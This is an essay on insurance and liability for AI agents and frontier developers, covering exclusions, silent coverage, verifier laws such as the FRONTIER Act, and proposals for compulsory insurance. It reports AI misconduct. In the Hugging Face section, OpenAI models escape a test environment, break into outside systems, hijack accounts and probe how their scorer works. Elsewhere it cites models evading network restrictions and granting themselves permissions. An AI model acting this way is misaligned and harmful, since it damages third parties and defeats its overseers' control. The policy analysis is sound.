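A single insurer may need years to collect enough claims to run that check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents that combines public reports with private claims and near misses. Its contributors include Weil and people at the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every proposal. The full plan, called an "AI insurance stack", has eight parts, from incident data and standards to pricing and claims handling.

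They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would reverse the practice in cyber insurance. A vendor's lawyers would still worry that plaintiffs could obtain the report, so they also ask governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents and to make voluntary reporting easier.

One precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists collected malpractice insurers' records of finished cases and used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to cut deaths sharply and lower premiums. The records were still useful after the lawsuits ended because the human body hadn't changed in the meantime. By the time a lawsuit over an AI agent ends, the vendor may have replaced the agent's model several times.

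This rapid change means that an insurer's records are soon out of date. The insurer therefore gives up little by sharing them, but its rivals also gain little. Records of how an attack worked or which safeguard failed may stay useful for longer than figures on how often a particular model went wrong.

In the longer run, Trout and colleagues want cloud companies and model suppliers to send insurers data on how clients use their agents and whether safeguards are switched on. An insurer could then see a change to a refund tool the day it happened instead of waiting for the next quarterly test. But a model supplier might be liable for a failure, which would give it a reason to send data selectively. The insurer would therefore need the right to check the supplier's data against the client's logs.

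## Frontier AI developers whose largest losses no insurer carries

The policies now on sale for AI agents pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that insurers specialising in AI put the biggest model developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the British AI insurer Testudo, said these developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

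Specialist insurers benefit from publicity about a shortage of cover, and a potential liability is not a forecast of what courts will award. But other evidence also suggests cover is scarce. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is at most 1% of a $30 billion liability and 0.1% of a $300 billion one. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount.

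Insurers won't sell most of the cover that frontier AI developers lack. A company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, but OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Insurance for losses between its reported $300 million of cover and that $130 billion would protect OpenAI's own money, so the company has a reason to buy it.

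### Exclusions

Insurers can avoid a stake in AI by excluding it from their ordinary policies. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure other people or damage their property. National Law Review describes what each one removes:

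| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse cover if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI.

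Many insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI but have not yet used it, so their retreat is less complete than the number of filings suggests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout so far as limited. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

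When an insurer excludes AI, the business using it bears the loss. If the business can't pay, the loss falls on the people it harmed. The business therefore has good reason to ask how safe the model is, but little power to get an answer. CSIS writes that even large customers accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual-property claims. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most 4% of its loss.

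An exclusion also changes which evidence the insurer and the client want. After a loss, the insurer gains by showing that AI was involved, and the client gains if there is no record that it was. National Law Review warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of the causes, because the standard forms exclude harm "arising out of" it. Neither side has to establish whether the AI system was reasonably safe.

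Policies written specifically for AI can have similar gaps. Bloomberg Law found some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the client can't explain. The black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover a frontier developer would want, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output.

### Marsh's objection

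Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wants insurers to stop excluding AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and would cause more uncertainty and more disputes over coverage. He said Marsh would advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if theirs imposed such exclusions.

Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a stake in clients finding their policies useful, but its warning about disputes is still convincing. AI is now part of ordinary office software, so an insurer with a broad exclusion could contest claims that have little to do with AI. Insurers can reply that without exclusions they must either cover AI risks they never priced into their premiums or turn down businesses that use AI.

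Removing the exclusions would not by itself produce safety data. If Marsh only persuades insurers to keep their old policies unchanged, they can go on covering AI without asking about it. Studer's letter does accept that AI agents acting on their own create new risks, which insurers, brokers and clients will have to work on together.

### Silent coverage

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, and so unpriced. Trout and colleagues gave the same figure for AI agents in a report that people at Aon contributed to, so the two estimates may not be independent.

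The insurer has to pay these claims but often doesn't know how much it could owe. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers said they collected little data on how clients use AI.

Insurers would eventually notice common losses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each paying $50,000 a year for $10 million of cover, and their use of AI adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a loss that uses up the full $10 million. The insurer would face two extra claims a year on average, costing $20 million out of $50 million in premiums, and would soon start asking what caused them. If the added chance were 0.002%, the insurer would wait an average of fifty years for the first such claim.

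An insurer that discovers silent coverage can add an exclusion at the next renewal, which is cheaper than investigating the risk. It can also contest a claim under the policy's existing terms. Bloomberg Law warns policyholders that older exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services or contractual liability can apply to AI claims, and considers these a greater worry for now than the new AI forms.

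### One fault and thousands of claims

Insurers most fear that one faulty model will harm many of their clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. If 10,000 businesses used the same model and each lost $5 million, their losses would total $50 billion, 125 times the loss Kalinich thought manageable.

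Taking on more clients who use the same model makes an insurer's worst year worse, as guaranteeing more mortgage bonds did for Ambac. Inspecting each client would not solve this, because a fault in the model could harm even clients who use it carefully. The insurer would need evidence from the developer, which may not be its client and has no duty to answer its questions. Sometimes the insurer can't test the model either. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

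Insurers could jointly test the leading models, as car insurers do with popular cars. But they will have no financial reason to do so once they have all excluded AI losses from their policies, because they will no longer pay for the harm a faulty model causes.

### Developers that insure themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives to insure themselves. A developer can also pay claims out of its own funds, as CSIS says Anthropic is doing with its copyright settlement.

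The developer's shareholders bear the uninsured loss. For accidents the company could survive, it has about as much financial reason as an insurer to estimate the risk correctly. But unlike an insurer, it also earns money from releasing the model.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. If releasing a model one month early raised that month's revenue by 5%, OpenAI would gain about $210 million. If the early release also carried a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the average loss would be $100 million, so releasing early would be worthwhile. If the true chance were 3%, the average loss would be $300 million and OpenAI should wait. Managers who want an early release have a reason to believe the 1% estimate. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would gain nothing from the extra sales and would lose heavily if it accepted the 1%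 estimate when the true chance was 3%.

A captive can bring back some outside scrutiny by buying reinsurance. The reinsurer would then have its own money at stake and a reason to examine the developer's records, though only for the share of the risk it took on.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus for its share offering, published in late October 2026, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company as saying that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

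This agrees with Lewin-Smith's account and comes from a buyer of insurance. But companies selling shares have a reason to describe every danger they can think of, since investors who were warned find it harder to sue. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings.

Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion. The new shareholders could lose that money if the company has misjudged its models, so they have a reason to want good safety data. But most of them can't inspect anything, and they can sell their shares if they become worried.

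A share offering can lead a developer to disclose safety information even when no insurer is involved. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that models had been seen getting around network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they did not have. To set a price, an insurer would also have had to estimate how often this happens and what it might cost. Anthropic warns investors about the danger but gives no probability of a catastrophe in the passages on insurance.

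OpenAI's insurance disclosures are not yet public. The company filed confidentially for an IPO, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It hopes to list its shares in 2027.

### Losses beyond the policy limit

The developer pays any loss above the policy limit until its money runs out. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand but had committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. OpenAI has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Neither company could pay victims all the money it has on hand and keep operating as before.

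If OpenAI caused $200 billion of harm and owed damages for all of it, insurers providing $300 million of cover would pay 0.15%. Even if OpenAI paid out all $130 billion on its balance sheet, the victims would be about $70 billion short. With a $300 million limit, the insurers would have little reason to ask whether a loss could reach $200 billion.

OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, and a disaster could destroy much of that value. Its owners therefore have a powerful reason to be careful, although that reason gets no stronger once an accident is bad enough to ruin the company. The people who would bear the remaining losses have the strongest interest in accurate safety data, but they usually don't know in advance that they will be the ones harmed.

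### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models touched no customer data.

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it seems to have borne the cost of its own response. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences. CSIS later wrote that OpenAI had not agreed.

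No insurer is publicly known to have paid for any of this. OpenAI's reported cover would have been enough for a $100 million claim, but no court has found that OpenAI owed Hugging Face anything. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* notes that the main US anti-hacking law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. It describes negligence as a better basis for a claim, because OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards and the closed environment failed to contain the models.

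Any cyber insurance that Hugging Face held might have been more useful, because a claim would not require proving that OpenAI was at fault. But Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* argues that insurers did not write current policies with fully autonomous systems in mind, so it is unclear whether such an attack counts as a covered event. A company whose own agent goes rogue could face a similar dispute. CSIS points out that the insurer might refuse to cover the agent's actions if the company's policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

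Insurers' first visible response to agents like these was to consider excluding them from coverage. Verisk's forms unit confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. Commercial AI tools had refused to process the attack code, so the company used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai to review more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

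In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the models were mostly trying to learn how their test's scorer worked, correcting the early explanation that they were mainly after the test's answers.

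Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had also accessed a customer account at another company, Modal. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and looked for flaws at Hugging Face as early as May, nearly two months before the breach.

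Within about six weeks of the first disclosure, the public had a more detailed account of the incident than cyber insurers usually get of their own clients' breaches, and no insurer was known to have produced any of it. Hugging Face had its own evidence and a reason to publish it, which made it harder for OpenAI to play down what happened. An insurer might even have made the reports less likely. If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI's liability insurer would have wanted to limit the damages, and its lawyers might have advised against publishing a detailed report, as lawyers often do after cyberattacks.

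This evidence came after the harm, though, and METR presumably needed records that only OpenAI could supply. A developer can cooperate with investigators after a famous accident and still refuse them access to less embarrassing failures. An insurer with a right to see test logs might have learned of the agents' behaviour in May, if OpenAI had noticed it.

An insurer relying on a questionnaire would probably have missed the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment. Mondaq suggests asking clients what access controls keep their agents within their intended scope. OpenAI could truthfully have answered that the environment was closed and had limited network access.

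Governments can also collect safety data without having money at stake. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. Insurers can't get a frequency like this from a single accident report, but it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use or what it would cost.

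### Directors' cover and the White House accord

In September 2026 six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested insurance could help enforce it. He argued that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny directors-and-officers coverage, which protects executives from personal liability.

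The threat of losing this cover could make executives more careful, because it puts their own money at risk. A director who read a warning about a dangerous model, did nothing and then lost the cover might have to pay for lawyers and damages personally. But companies often reimburse their directors for such costs, and a developer with over $100 billion could afford to. The threat would be strongest when the company was bankrupt or the law stopped it from paying.

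The suggestion also gives the insurer little reason to examine safety data in advance. The insurer could collect the premium, wait for a claim and then look for a report that lets it refuse payment. Directors' cover mostly concerns lawsuits by shareholders and regulators, so the insurer would care more about whether executives misled investors than about harm to a company like Hugging Face. If the policy already excluded AI, as some insurers now propose, executives would have no AI cover to lose.

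Executives could also protect their cover by discouraging written reports, as cyber lawyers already do. An insurer could reduce this risk by asking for all internal safety reports before renewing the policy. Directors would then be safer reporting problems than hiding them, provided the insurer accepted disclosed problems or required the developer to fix them, and kept the right to rescind the policy over hidden ones. According to Sellers, Anthropic told investors that its directors' insurance was becoming more expensive. The increase doesn't show that insurers are asking for safety reports, since newly listed companies often pay more for this cover because they have more shareholders who might sue.

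## Licensed verifiers or insurers as judges of frontier AI safety

American lawmakers who want outside checks on frontier developers have mostly turned to government-licensed private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), rather than insurers. An IVO judges a developer's safety work but carries none of the developer's liability. The bills that would create IVOs limit their financial ties to the AI industry to keep them impartial. Weil would rather have a judge with a large financial tie to the developer, so long as the judge loses money when the developer causes harm.

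### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has worked on the idea with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls it "regulatory markets". In her version, as Weil describes it, governments license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers must pay these regulators for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law.

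The state decides how safe developers must be, and the verifiers work out how to measure that safety. Supporters favor this division because legislators understand AI systems less well than developers do, and a test written into law soon goes out of date. The developer typically chooses and pays its verifier.

Supporters expect competition to improve the tests, since a verifier with outdated methods should lose clients to a better one. They also rely on the government's power to revoke licences. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, because rival verifiers could "sharpen their methods" and officials could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

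Competition improves the tests only if developers want better ones. Some may, because customers, investors or courts could give more weight to a certificate from a demanding verifier, but a developer with something to hide would look for a lenient verifier.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would require every "very large" frontier developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

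The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or escaping control.

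Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to their staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to soften a report before officials see it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and write detailed rules on their conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception would give an IVO a strong reason to report flaws in writing, whereas lawyers handling cyber insurance claims usually discourage written reports. An IVO might also protect itself by listing every conceivable flaw, and officials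 would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revision would also keep stronger state laws in force, many of which the original would have overridden. Ten days later she had not released the full text. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

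### Connecticut, Virginia and California

Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not give them complete immunity. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law, SB 5, although a technology trade group asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Virginia has only told a state commission to study the IVO model.

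California's SB 813 was still alive in July, when Weil wrote that it had failed for the session. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and records that the Senate had passed it by 31 votes to 7. It became law on 9 September, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* announced. Connecticut had enacted its pilot months earlier, although McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation.

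The final law dropped the liability shield that Weil objected to. An early draft made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption, which the victim could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

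No developer in California has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write rules for approving and suspending IVOs. The July version of the bill still called for a commission to write safety standards. The final version only has the agency consider standards written by others, so California will approve verifiers without setting a level of safety for them to enforce.

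The law lets an IVO take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The company can still hire a different IVO the following year.

### Weil's case for insurers

Weil argues that a developer free to choose its IVO will pick the most lenient one. Competition for repeat business then rewards leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. A liability shield makes this worse, because the developer needs only to satisfy the IVO, even when another precaution would reduce more risk for the same money.

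Weil doubts that the threat of losing a licence can correct this. Officials would need enough expertise to question an IVO's technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government reliably had both, he argues, it would have much less reason to hand verification to private firms.

He therefore wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, with insurers replacing the verifiers. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to do the testing. The insurer would then lose money if the test results were wrong, as in Ronen's plan for insurers to hire companies' auditors. The developer would get no legal immunity, and the insurer could make cover conditional on fixing a safety problem.

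The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers followed the usual rules on solvency and conduct. Weil thinks neither task requires officials to judge which AI models are safe.

### How much a licence is worth

Good evidence from other markets supports the first step of Weil's argument. S&P raised its ratings after issuers began paying for them, and auditors in Gujarat reported more violations once factories could no longer choose their auditors. The pressure to please clients could be stronger in frontier AI because so few developers would need an IVO. An IVO with only two developers as clients could lose half its income by offending one.

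Whether the licence outweighs that pressure depends on how often officials catch a lenient verifier. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of five clients, and its licence is worth $100 million to its owners. Suppose also that it loses the licence only if a client it wrongly passed has a serious accident and officials trace the accident back to its work. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year and officials trace half of them, passing a client with weak safeguards costs the IVO an average of $500,000 a year, which is less than the $2 million it earns by keeping the client.

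If officials instead repeated some of the IVO's tests and had a 10% chance each year of catching the bad assessment and revoking the licence, leniency would cost $10 million a year. Fathom's confidence in revocation is therefore reasonable only if somebody checks the verifiers before an accident. As Weil says, checking them takes expertise, but repeating a sample of tests takes less than designing a complete set of safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary consult panels of experts about licences.

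### A requirement to buy what nobody sells

Weil would require developers to buy catastrophe cover because he thinks it is missing for lack of demand. But by Lewin-Smith's account, the largest developers already want far more cover than anyone sells, and a legal requirement would add to that demand without increasing the supply.

Compulsory insurance might attract some insurers by giving them more clients. An insurer that expects only a few voluntary clients may not think it worth employing people who can test frontier models, but compulsory premiums could pay for them. This would do less to attract insurers who stay away because one fault could cause thousands of claims at once.

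If the law required $10 billion of cover and no insurer offered it, frontier development would stop without anyone having examined a model. Weil says the system is working when a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. That is reasonable when the premium reflects evidence about the developer's practices. Michigan's station owners could replace an old tank to get insurance, but nobody knows what a frontier developer would have to change to get $10 billion of cover.

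Legislators could begin by requiring an amount of coverage that insurers already sell, such as the $300 million OpenAI reportedly has, and raise it later. Until they do, an insurer would have little reason to study a possible $10 billion loss.

To choose between those amounts, officials would need some view of how much damage a model could do, so Weil underestimates the expertise required. To check an insurer's solvency, they would also need to judge how likely large claims are to arrive together, which most regulators of bond insurers got wrong in the 2000s.

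The cost would also fall unevenly on developers. At the rates Trout expects for catastrophic AI risks, $10 billion of cover would cost more than $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but it would take all the revenue of a developer that brings in $1 billion a year. Weil would let the minimum cover vary with the circumstances, which could let smaller developers pay less, though a small company can also train a dangerous model.

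Some of the extra insurance would pay for losses that other policies already cover. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which Robinette reproduces, the law professor Mark Geistfeld points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If an AI company's liability insurer also covers their injuries, customers pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. Geistfeld is objecting to strict liability for AI companies, which Weil's plan does not necessarily require. The objection matters most for common injuries and less for disasters that few victims have insured against.

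### Pricing without a record of losses

Critics doubt that anyone can reliably price catastrophic AI risk. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, not an exact probability, and can charge more where evidence is limited. Insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had long records of losses.

These examples show that insurers sometimes sell cover without much data, but not that their prices were accurate. Cyber premiums are still crude, and there is little evidence that nuclear insurers judged their risk well.

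Weil also expects the extra charge for uncertainty to work as a tax on secrecy, since a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. But the saving depends on the size of the policy. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss that uses up a $300 million policy is between 1% and 4%, and charges for 4%. Leaving out expenses and profit, the premium is $12 million. Tests that convince the insurer the chance is only 1% would cut the premium to $3 million. The $9 million saved is less than two hours' revenue for OpenAI, at its annualised rate of about $50 billion. With a $10 billion policy, the same tests would save $300 million, or a little over two days' revenue.

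With coverage limits like today's, a premium discount would not persuade a large developer to reveal much. Mandatory insurance would give the insurer far more influence, because a developer that no insurer accepted could not legally operate.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to open their records to IVOs on request, while Weil's insurers would have to negotiate for the same access. Giving insurers that legal right too would strengthen their position, since none of them could then attract a client by promising to ask for less.

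### Developers would choose their insurers too

A developer could shop for a lenient insurer, as it could for a lenient IVO. Weil relies on the insurer's own losses to prevent this, but many cyber insurers kept their questionnaires despite such losses because they feared annoying clients. Frontier developers would be few and very large clients, so an insurer might fear losing one even more.

Price competition adds the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic insurer gets the client. The law could reduce this problem by requiring at least three insurers to share each policy at a common price. If five insurers estimated a 3% risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, the developer would have to pay enough to satisfy the third most optimistic, whose estimate is correct. The requirement would not help if all five relied on the same mistaken model. The insurers would also need to do their own assessments,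 since otherwise two of them might copy the other one.

### Yearly policies and new models

Another objection is that nobody can write a multi-year policy for a technology that changes within months. Weil replies that commercial liability policies normally last one year and cover a company's operations as a whole, not each product. Workers' compensation insurers, for example, charge a premium based on the employer's estimated payroll and adjust it at the end of the year to match the actual payroll.

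AI policies would work in a similar way. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates to a model. The insurer would have to reassess the developer for a new frontier training run or a release of a model's weights, the numerical values that let other people run and modify it. It would also have to do so if a model showed abilities beyond those it had evaluated.

An insurer can check a payroll against tax and bank records, but it learns of an AI model's unexpected ability only if someone tests for it and reports the result. A developer that wanted to avoid a higher premium might postpone the test. To address this, the policy could set a schedule of tests and let the insurer's own specialists run them.

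The new assessment would also have to begin before a model is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had bought access to them. An insurer that waited for the product launch would have missed the danger. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring IVOs to assess developers' internal use of their models as well as public releases.

Releasing a model's weights creates a different problem, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. An insurer could approve the release, collect a year's premium and decline to renew, while the model went on causing harm for years. Unless the policy covered later harm from that year's releases, the insurer would have little reason to consider what might happen after the policy expired.

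### Publishing the insurer's assessment

A premium is a poor measure of losses too large for the insurer ever to pay, so Weil adds a duty to disclose risk assessments, liability for false ones, and direct public oversight of the most extreme risks.

Rival insurers could use a published assessment too. If one insurer spends $2 million testing a developer and has to publish the results, another can read them and charge $1 million less. Abraham and Schwarcz raised the same problem about safety research, and compulsory disclosure would make it worse. Insurers could share the cost of testing, as car insurers do for crash tests, or give their full assessments to a regulator and publish only the main findings.

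Liability for false assessments could expose an insurer to losses above its policy limit. If an insurer with a $300 million limit falsely stated that it had tested a model's containment, and the model then escaped and caused $5 billion in damage, victims might sue the insurer for far more than $300 million. That risk would give the insurer a strong reason to tell the truth, but also a reason not to sell the policy.

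Courts could punish a false statement about whether a test took place, but they would find it much harder to decide whether an estimate was false. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand could have been right even if the disaster happened the next day. Insurers would probably describe their estimates as opinions, as the rating agencies did, and write as little as possible about facts such as whether a test took place.

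Insurers would also have the same reason to be vague as the cyber insurers who went without forensic reports, since a frank account of weak safeguards would help victims win damages from the developer they insure. An IVO may want to please the developer that hired it, but it lacks this reason to be vague because it doesn't pay the developer's damages.

California's new law could give an insurer conflicting incentives. It would want a strict private assessment to set the premium, but a favourable audit to show a court. It might pay for careful tests itself while encouraging the developer to get its official audit from the most lenient IVO. Weil's plan would prevent this only if the insurer had to disclose the private assessment as well.

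### An amendment to the FRONTIER Act

Weil thinks compulsory insurance is politically realistic because the FRONTIER Act already contains licensed verifiers, federal oversight and audits. He says linking these to insurance would take only an amendment. He also says drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show they can pay for the harm they cause.

The amendment would have to change one of the bill's basic principles, the independence of assessors. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. For the separate yearly audits of large frontier developers, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An insurer that collects a developer's premiums and pays its damages might fail both tests. Congress would have to decide that some financial ties make an assessor more reliable.

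The large developers also seem to be thinking of auditors, not insurers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. The California committee's analysis describes an Anthropic proposal for independent evaluators who have no financial interest in the developer and publish reviews of its risk reports. Regular audits would cost these companies much less than compulsory insurance cover for billions of dollars.

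Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That may help stricter AI bills, but Democrats won't necessarily choose insurance. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and has said outside audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X.

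### Assigning verifiers at random

Congress could also respond to Weil's objection by taking the choice of verifier away from developers. The Commerce Department could randomly assign a licensed IVO to each developer and pay it from a fund to which all very large developers contribute. A second IVO could repeat some of the first one's tests, and the fund could pay a bonus when the results agreed. A system much like this made auditors in Gujarat far more truthful, although those auditors did not provide insurance.

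This would remove the pressure at the centre of Weil's argument, because an IVO could no longer win clients by being lenient. It would also be a smaller change to the FRONTIER Act than compulsory insurance and would not depend on insurers offering billions of dollars of cover. Verifiers could still compete if the department gave more work to those whose results others could reproduce most reliably.

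Some pressure would remain because a handful of IVOs would repeatedly assess the same few developers, whereas Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of factories. IVO staff might also hope for jobs at those developers. The IVOs might learn to protect one another when repeating one another's tests, so the department would need a few testers from outside the group.

The developer might also ignore what the IVO found. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator punished the worst violations. Trahan's revision would let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, which would give them a similar reason to act on an honest report. An insurer can apply pressure without waiting for officials, by refusing to renew a policy the developer is legally required to have.

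Random assignment would work best for findings that a second team can reproduce, such as how often a model escapes a test environment. But the FRONTIER Act also requires an IVO to weigh a model's benefits against the probability and size of a catastrophe. Two honest IVOs could agree on every test result and still differ tenfold on that probability. An insurer would face the same difficulty, and would have a financial reason to resolve it only for losses it expected to pay.

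## Losses too large for private insurers

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers bore $32.5 billion of that, their largest loss from any event until then. They then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

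Trout recounts that major building projects and commercial flights stopped because banks often lend only to borrowers who carry terrorism cover. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which backed private insurers with federal money.

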